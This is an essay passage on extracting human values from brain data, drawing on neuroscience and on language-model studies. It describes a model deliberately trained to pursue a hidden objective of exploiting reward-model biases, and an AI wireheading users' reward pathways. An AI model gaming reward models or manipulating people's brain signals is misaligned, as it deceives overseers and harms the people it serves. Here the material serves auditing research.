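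The monkey switches from its favourite drink to the other one when the ratio between the amounts offered is high enough. If it is indifferent between four drops of the other drink and one drop of its favourite, the favourite is worth four times as much per drop, and every offer can be valued on a single scale. This is like adjusting the odds of a gamble until an agent is indifferent, except that the experimenters adjusted the amount of liquid.

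Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of neurons from this experiment:

- Offer value cells track the value of one of the two drinks on offer.
- Chosen value cells track the value of whichever drink the monkey picks.
- Taste cells track which drink it picks, regardless of the amount.

In the example, a chosen value cell would respond about equally to one drop of the favourite and four drops of the other drink, although the taste and amount differ. The side on which a drink appeared made no difference, nor did the direction in which the monkey moved its eyes to choose it. These three variables explained the neurons' activity better than alternatives such as the total value of both offers.

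Other laboratories found similar signals when the options differed in delay, probability or effort. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value this trade implied. Brain imaging studies in people have examined trades between money and food, and hypothetical choices about how many lives to try to save.

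Camille and colleagues found that patients with orbitofrontal damage were more likely than healthy people to make circular choices between foods, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no utility function can represent. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation in monkeys disrupted the comparison between two offers without changing the value of either. So there is decent evidence that some brains value different goods on a common scale and use those values to choose.

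### Dopamine and surprise

A second line of research concerns neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a task in which a monkey touches a lever after a light comes on and receives fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fire a short burst when the juice arrives. After several days, they fire the burst when the light appears, and the juice itself has no effect. If the monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice, the neurons drop below their normal firing rate exactly when the juice was due.

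This pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the temporal difference error:

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma \hat{V}(t+1) - \hat{V}(t).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\hat{V}(t)$ is the animal's prediction at that time of all future reward. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive $\delta$ means things have turned out better than expected. If the juice is worth 1 and we set $\gamma$ to 1 for simplicity, the formula reproduces the bursts and the dip.

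| Event | Reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An animal can use $\delta$ to correct its predictions and to repeat whatever it did just before a pleasant surprise. But $\delta$ is a poor guide to how much anyone values anything. A slice of cake that the woman fully expects produces no burst, however good it is. To recover the reward we would have to rearrange the formula,

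$$r(t) = \delta(t) + \hat{V}(t) - \gamma \hat{V}(t+1),$$

and find her predictions elsewhere in the brain. Even then, we would only recover the $r$ that trains her. The model takes $r$ as an input and doesn't explain why juice is worth 1.

The dopamine signal also does not indicate what the reward was. The same neurons respond similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, and Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning only from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty. They expected other parts of the brain to keep track of the details.

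### Copying out the numbers

The orbitofrontal signals look more promising because they concern particular goods. But the brain seems to assign values to whatever is on offer, rather than keep a fixed list of goods and their values in this area. A neuron that tracks the value of grape juice in one set of choices may track kiwi punch in the next, and researchers quoted by WashU Medicine concluded that no cell is permanently assigned to one juice. A simulator could run that process on any pair of options the woman can understand, but someone would still have to present the options to her, and most outcomes an AI might bring about are harder to present than a drink.

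The scale also changes, because an offer value cell's sensitivity is inversely proportional to the range of values available, according to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*. If a cell can add up to 20 spikes per second to its resting rate, each drop adds ten spikes per second when offers range from zero to two drops, but only two when they range from zero to ten. An increase of ten spikes per second could therefore mean one drop or five, depending on the range.

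This problem is probably solvable. The same experiments found that changing the range doesn't change what the monkeys prefer, so something in the decision circuit must correct for the range. A complete brain record would include this correction, and a patient researcher might work out how to apply it.

Disagreement between brain areas is harder to deal with. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, striatum and thalamus as well as the orbitofrontal cortex, and notes that disabling the orbitofrontal cortex has had conflicting effects on choice. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, severely disrupted mice's choices by switching off the lateral part of the area, while *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from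 switching off the part nearer the middle. Miller, Botvinick and Brody, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that rodents use these signals to learn rather than to choose.

These areas do not all carry the same signals. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports that, when researchers ran the same experiment on two areas in the same monkeys, the anterior cingulate cortex tracked the value of the chosen drink and the monkey's eye movements, but not the values of the individual offers. If two areas rank the woman's options differently, we face the labelling problem again.

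### A stronger signal at midnight

Even with a good reading of the woman's orbitofrontal cortex, a stronger signal for cake at midnight than for fruit at noon wouldn't establish that she wanted the cake more. Suppose a cell adds 20 spikes for the best option available and proportionally fewer for the others. At noon she is in a café where the best option is worth $4 to her, and the cell adds 10 spikes for the fruit, so the fruit is worth $2. At midnight the best option in her kitchen is worth $2 to her, and the cell adds 15 spikes for the cake, so the cake is worth only $1.50.

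We could avoid this by comparing both foods at midnight. Then the signal for cake would presumably be stronger, since she eats it. Her appetite may explain part of the difference from noon. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, they lost interest in some rewards faster than in others, and the activity of their orbitofrontal neurons changed accordingly. Rolls (2025), in *Reward specific satiety and motivation*, proposed how connections between neurons could produce this effect.

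This is good evidence that the neurons track what an animal wants at the moment, so we can't use their activity to choose between what the woman wants at noon and what she wants at midnight.

The signal might already take her vow into account. Suppose the cake's taste is worth 5 to her at midnight, guilt about the vow subtracts 1, and the fruit is worth 3. A cell that combined these values would signal 4 for the cake, more than for the fruit. This would show that she chooses the cake despite her vow, which we could also learn by watching her eat. If the signal ignored the vow, someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

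### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1990s that the brain handles wanting a reward and liking it separately. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar on their tongues. They seem to like the sugar as much as before but have lost the drive to get it. The reverse can happen in addiction, when people crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

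Most studies of value in the brain measure something closer to wanting than to pleasure. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that "subjective value" in economics refers to what an individual chooses, not to conscious pleasure. *Economic and social values in the brain* divides the signals into the value of a reward while someone is receiving it, the value they expect from it, and the value that guides their decision.

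The woman might therefore crave the cake strongly at midnight but enjoy it only moderately. An AI that maximised her wanting would serve cake, and one that maximised her liking would serve fruit if she enjoyed that more. Neither AI would be safe with much power. Rats with an electrode near their dopamine pathways press a bar to stimulate themselves, often in preference to food and sex, so an AI told to maximise the wanting signal would have the obvious shortcut of stimulating those pathways directly. An AI told to maximise liking could do the same with the circuits for pleasure. The vow fits neither category well, because she may keep it without craving fruit or enjoying it.

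### One system out of three

In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, published "The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)" on LessWrong. The post drew on a theory that three systems in the brain value our options and all influence our choices. Muehlhauser suggested that one of these systems might be the right one to read a utility function from.

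- The Pavlovian system produces inborn reactions, such as approaching food and backing away from pain.
- The model-free system repeats what has worked before. It stores how well an action has turned out without storing why.
- The model-based system predicts what each action would lead to, evaluates the results and plans accordingly.

An experimenter can tell the last two apart by poisoning cheese that a rat has learned to get by pressing a lever. A rat acting from habit may keep pressing, because its stored value for the lever hasn't changed. A rat that plans would stop, because it can foresee getting cheese it no longer wants.

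Muehlhauser thought that people's choices might violate the axioms because these systems disagree, and that the model-based system alone might have something like a utility function. He expected that, on reflection, he would accept that system's preferences as his values and reject the other two as substitutes that evolved because planning takes a lot of computation. He admitted that nobody knew whether the model-based system's preferences were coherent. He also passed on Yudkowsky's warning that someone might keep only the coherent system and then discover that love and friendship were in the other two.

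The proposal would work well for the woman if she ate cake at midnight only out of habit, or as a reflex when she saw it on the counter. An AI could then disregard both and buy fruit. But the model-based system takes her current state into account, including hunger. If she wakes up hungry, checks which shops are open and crosses town for a cake, she is planning quite well.

Brain research might show which system produced a choice, but it can't show that the planning system is the one that counts. Muehlhauser's preference for that system is a normative assumption. I suspect many readers would share it for habits like reaching for a light switch that someone has moved. They might hesitate over a father who picks up his crying baby before he has thought about it, because few people would call that a mere substitute for what he values.

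### The case against values in the brain

Everything so far has assumed that the brain computes values of some kind. Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that it usually doesn't. By "value" they mean a single number for how much something is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain can probably work out such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it normally chooses that way.

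One reason some researchers doubt that the brain computes values is that people can choose without them. Someone looking for a flat could compare the rents, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large, and otherwise compare the next feature. This method never gives either flat an overall score. Simple rules like this reproduce many of the odd choices that psychologists have found, including some circular ones, where people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

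Learning doesn't require such numbers either. In one standard method, a program called an actor adjusts how strongly it favours each action according to whether the results beat expectations. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes one of the best actions, but nobody could tell from these strengths that the second action was worth two drops, or that the fourth was as good as the third. If the woman learned to choose food this way, a perfect record of the part of her brain that chooses would contain no utilities.

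Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that suggests people learn in roughly this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one. That makes sense if they had stored only which option to favour in each pair, but not if they had stored what each option was worth.

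They also doubt that the monkey recordings show neurons encoding value. Many neurons in the area respond more to better options, others respond less, and most show no relation to value. With only a few options, neurons that merely identify the option could produce this mixture by chance. A neuron's responses can rank three drinks in six orders, and two of those run from worst to best or best to worst, so a third of identity cells with random responses would look like value cells. With four drinks, one in twelve would.

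Their proposed test is to show a monkey two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together, in a combination it has never seen, and check whether its neurons respond as they do to one offer of 0.10 ml. Values on a common scale should add up in this way, but labels for familiar pictures should not. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had run this test.

### Replies from the defenders

Much of the dispute concerns an older experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence that the neurons carry the result of a comparison and so can't supply the values being compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already interpreted it as the rescaling described above. They also cite *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*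 (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007), which found that neurons tracking one juice did so in the same way whichever other juice was on offer.

The defenders have a stronger argument in the stimulation experiments, which changed choices by interfering with the area directly. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, propose that the area represents how a task or environment works, and that the brain uses this representation to predict outcomes, including valuable ones. Disrupting the representation would also disrupt choices. In 2025, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* still treated the value theory as one of several accounts of the area, although it described the evidence for value neurons as extensive.

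The two sides may disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, call the area a "value-making" network, and if the brain makes values when it needs them, those values may depend on how a choice is presented. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that monkeys chose less accurately when two offers came one after the other, and tended to favour the second. The simulated woman might likewise give different answers depending on whether she was offered fruit or cake first.

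One of Hayden and Niv's objections holds even if the defenders are right about all the recordings. Researchers decide which neurons carry value by checking whether their activity matches an animal's choices. Suppose the activity of some of the woman's neurons still favoured fruit at midnight while she ate the cake. Those neurons might represent what she values but fails to act on, yet the usual test would not count them as value neurons. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", because there is no independent measure of value to check the neurons against. Anyone who wanted to treat the neurons' activity as evidence of her real values would need a reason from outside neuroscience.

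### Inborn rewards and learned plans

Hayden and Niv's alternative still needs rewards, because an actor can't learn which actions turn out better than expected unless something determines what counts as good. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes a common scale for rewards in this sense. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory about where those rewards come from.

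In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that the brain combines large learning algorithms with a much smaller set of evolved reflexes. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns its contents during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. These drives act as the brain's reward function. Byrnes thinks that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come from them directly or indirectly. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis of the research, but it remains one researcher's theory, and nobody has yet invented the learning algorithm at its centre.

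If Byrnes is right, a brain record contains a reward function in a small and fairly predictable place, but it is probably the wrong function. The innate drives evolved to train people, and people often don't endorse what the drives reward. Someone who has never tried heroin may avoid it precisely because they know how rewarding it would be. An AI that maximised the reward from the woman's innate drives might keep her fed, warm and surrounded by convincing imitations of people who admire her.

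Her vow would be in the learning subsystem, among the plans and ideas that have come to appeal to her. She may have made it because people she admired kept their promises, and an inborn wish for their approval made this matter to her. A woman with the same drives but a different childhood might not have made the vow. To find out what this woman values, we would have to read the learning subsystem, whose contents differ from person to person.

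Even there, the same act can fit two descriptions. "Have some cake" and "break my promise" both describe what she does at midnight, and one can attract her while the other puts her off. Which description guides her depends largely on what she is thinking about when she opens the fridge. A good enough reading of her brain could give us the strength of both reactions, but a utility function assigns only one number to that outcome.

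## What complete access to simpler systems has revealed

Neuroscientists argue about value signals using recordings from a small share of an animal's neurons. A complete record and a simulator would remove this limit on their data and might settle many of the arguments. Researchers can test whether complete access helps this much by studying systems they can already inspect fully, such as an old computer chip or a language model whose files they have. A few very small animals are becoming nearly as accessible.

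### A chip treated as an animal

The MOS 6502 processor, or a nearly identical chip, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. A team called Visual6502 removed the casing from a 6502, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The resulting simulator tracks every transistor and wire accurately enough to run the original games.

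In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a simulated chip as an animal whose three behaviours were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They studied it with standard neuroscience methods. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each result against that knowledge, which nobody can do with a brain.

None of the methods led to the correct description of how the processor works, which is simple. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Then it reads the next instruction.

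One method was to destroy each transistor in turn and see whether the games still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, but these transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. A careless researcher might have concluded from the test that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

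Another method resembles the search for value neurons. Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found some with a strong relationship, but knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed had no direct connection to pixel brightness. The activity probably followed brightness because both vary between stages of a game.

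The other methods did a little better. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of its arithmetic. In Pitfall, it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised all the chip's activity as six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and one of which matched its switching between reading and writing memory. These findings are true, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

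The experiment was limited because Jonas and Kording used mostly classic methods and recorded the chip only while it started three games. Simpler programs might have isolated a single operation. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too quickly from processors to brains, though in several ways the chip should have been easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

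"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that someone who already suspected the chip contained an adder might be able to find it. I think this is the most useful point for extraction, because we can easily test a guess about an adder by giving the circuit two numbers and checking the sum. We can't check a guess about what the woman values in the same way.

Even a full understanding of the processor would not explain the games it runs. Donkey Kong is a program that the chip reads from memory, and the same chip also runs Pitfall. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns its contents during a person's life, someone could perfectly understand how the woman's cortex learns and still know nothing about her vow.

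### How close anyone is to a brain record

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and recordings of activity show what those neurons do. The 2014 thought experiment assumes both, along with a program that correctly predicts behaviour, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress on all three.

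| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded together | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, about 300 neurons | About ten complete maps | About half | Crawling and basic responses to the senses |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and a male nervous system | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
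| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million, or 1% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Very small samples, from patients | Tests of whether computers could cope with the scale |

Mapping the worm's wiring has not been enough to explain its behaviour. Researchers published the first map in 1986, and the worm's entire nervous system has fewer neurons than the 6502 has transistors. Yet nobody has recorded 90% of those neurons at once, and no model reproduces everything a worm does. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

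Models can learn from recordings of neural activity without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the networks predicted what the neurons would do for up to about 20 seconds. But they did not predict movement or responses to the outside world. A simulator would have to remain accurate for 12 hours to predict what the woman will do at midnight from what happened at noon.

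The mouse map covers about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published a model of the same part of the brain, the visual cortex, that predicts how neurons respond to new types of stimulus. It does not predict what the mouse will do in response to what it sees.

Complete access to a human brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Recording the activity of every neuron in a living human brain may be harder still, because physical limits stop researchers from imaging deep tissue quickly without harming it.

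The same report distinguishes simulations, which only match a system's outputs, from emulations, which also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. A simulator in the 2014 sense only has to match outputs, but it has to do so in every situation, and copying the causes may be the only way to achieve that.

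### The fly that nobody uploaded

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), he also claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. A video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, next to a flickering picture of its brain.

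Philip Shiu and colleagues built the brain model in 2024 from the wiring map of a female fly's brain. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that they gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, and multiplying by a single number found by trial and error. Even with these simplifications, the model could predict which neurons respond to particular stimuli and identify pathways for feeding and grooming.

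Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected this model to a virtual body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands towards the body. Separate controllers turn those commands into movement. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects things like turning. They call the visual activity in the video "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

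The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington made a similar point by connecting a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and training the combination to walk. They called it a digital sphinx.

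The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thought that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was fair to say the result was not "a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

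The sphinx is a physical analogue of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With enough training in between, even a worm's nervous system can produce a fly's walk, so we can infer little from the walk about what produces it.

The virtual fly also lacks most of what a study of its values would need. Eon Systems says the model largely leaves out hunger, learning and hormones. A real fly responds differently to sugar once it has eaten enough, but the virtual fly's response would presumably stay the same. A utility function extracted from it would therefore reflect the modellers' simplification.

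A more complete map became popular in September 2026. It covers more than 166,000 neurons of a male fly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Programmers soon used it to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber version's creator said it had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. Mineault does think the nerve cord could matter a great deal for future simulations, because it lets researchers connect the brain to the muscles without relying on ready-made controllers.

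### Running a brain model backwards

Researchers have also modeled human brain activity, at much lower resolution. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model trained on over 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. Given a video, a sound recording or text, it predicts the pattern of activity a scanner would record.

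In April 2026, Bracher, Intes and Radev, in *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, tried to run a foundation model of brain function in reverse, from brain activity to whatever caused it. If this works, perhaps a similar program could work backwards to values.

1. They chose six numbers between 0 and 1 at random. These set how positive, energetic, forceful, subjective, certain and formal a piece of text should be.
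2. A language model wrote five news headlines to match the numbers, and a speech program read them aloud.
3. TRIBE v2 predicted the brain's response at 20,484 points on its surface.
4. After up to 20,000 examples, a neural network learned to estimate the six numbers from the predicted responses.

The network recovered the numbers approximately, and more accurately than a language model that guessed them from the headlines. It worked best on headlines written by the language model that had produced its training examples. Bracher and colleagues then tried it on real headlines from four news organisations. The results looked plausible, but nobody knew the true numbers to check them against.

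For the reversal, the network used TRIBE v2's predictions rather than any person's brain activity. Bracher and colleagues say their results are about information in the model, not measurements of people. The predictions were also for an average subject, so they couldn't distinguish the woman from anyone else.

The six numbers also describe the headlines, not readers' opinions of them. A headline about a growing cake industry would score as positive whether or not the reader liked cake. The method worked because Bracher and colleagues had chosen the numbers themselves, so they had the right answer for every training example. Training a similar network to find values would require thousands of brains whose values were already known. Kosoy's plan to practise on artificial agents ran into the same difficulty.

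Bracher and colleagues suggest that the technique could help design stimuli that produce a chosen brain state, and mention marketing as one use. An AI that maximised a signal in the woman's brain would have a strong incentive to use the technique to design stimuli that increase that signal.

### Utilities from half a thousand outcomes

Language models come much closer to the 2014 premises than any animal does. Developers can copy all of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and record all its internal activity as it answers. They can also reset it and ask the same question again. Armstrong would call this white-box knowledge, since the weights come without labels.

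*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this access for something very like extraction. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used a program to pick the most informative ones.

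A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treated each outcome's utility as a random number with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how much it varies. To find how likely a model is to prefer $x$ to $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread,

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

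and convert $z$ into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If fruit has an average of 1, cake has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model picks fruit 84% of the time. A computer program adjusts all the averages and variances until they match the observed choices as closely as possible.

This procedure produces numbers for any set of answers, even random ones, so their fit to the answers matters. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected if a model answered by tossing a coin.

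Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the function still doesn't explain a good share of the choices.

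Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This resembles the discovery of value neurons and has the same weakness. The probes learned from utilities fitted to the model's choices, so they can show that the information is present but not that the choices were mistaken.

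### What the wording hides

The answers also depended on how Mazeika and colleagues asked the questions. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so they asked each question in both orders and combined the results. This is sensible, but the combined results can't distinguish a model that always answers "A" from one that has considered both outcomes and is indifferent between them, because each model picks each outcome half the time.

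The same thing would happen with the woman. If we asked her to choose between fruit and cake equally often at noon and at midnight, then pooled her answers, she would choose each food half the time. The fit would give the two foods equal averages, and an AI would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care what is in the kitchen, even though she cares enough to make a vow about it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many separate comparisons that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also note that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. They consider the comparisons more revealing, and they may be right, since a model could have learned the polite answer to an obvious question. But the comparisons could equally be picking up quirks in how the model handles country names, and the access that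 comes with owning the model's weights doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may answer differently, but the response of Mazeika and colleagues offers a more lasting lesson. After finding utility functions they considered disturbing, they proposed changing the models to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly. Their coherence tests couldn't show that trading ten lives for one was wrong. They knew it was because of their own values, and few people would object to their applying those values to a language model. If the same procedure produced a disturbing function for the woman, somebody would have to decide whether the function was an error or revealed something true about her.

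### An objective planted on purpose

Nobody could check whether the values inferred from GPT-4o were correct, because nobody knew beforehand what it was supposed to value. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, avoided this problem by deliberately giving a model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it.

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores answers. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents describing odd biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the biases. It also began exploiting others that it had encountered only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of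 getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Between them, those three used conversations designed to draw out the objective, searches of the training data, and a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had neither its weights nor its training data.

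The result is encouraging for extraction, though it comes from only four teams and one model. Judging by its behaviour alone, a model that puts chocolate in a savoury recipe might simply like chocolate. The successful teams found the real explanation. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's concession that looking inside an agent might reveal what its behaviour can't.

The woman would be harder to study in most respects. The planted objective can be stated in a sentence, and its designers had trained the model to pursue it consistently. Her values are too many to state that briefly, conflict with one another, and may not amount to an objective at all. The teams could also search the model's training data. The nearest equivalent for her is everything that has ever happened to her, but a brain record would contain only what she remembers and any traces left by the rest.

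Researchers can copy a language model, rerun it and alter any part of it, none of which they can do to a living brain. But the 2014 premises include a simulator, which would allow the same experiments if it reproduced the woman's neurons as well as her behaviour. Her auditors could then switch off the midnight craving and see whether she still had doubts about the vow.

Marks and colleagues could tell that three teams had succeeded because they had a record of the model's objective. If two teams studying a simulated brain reported that the woman really wants fruit and two reported that she really wants cake, there would still be no such record to compare their answers with.
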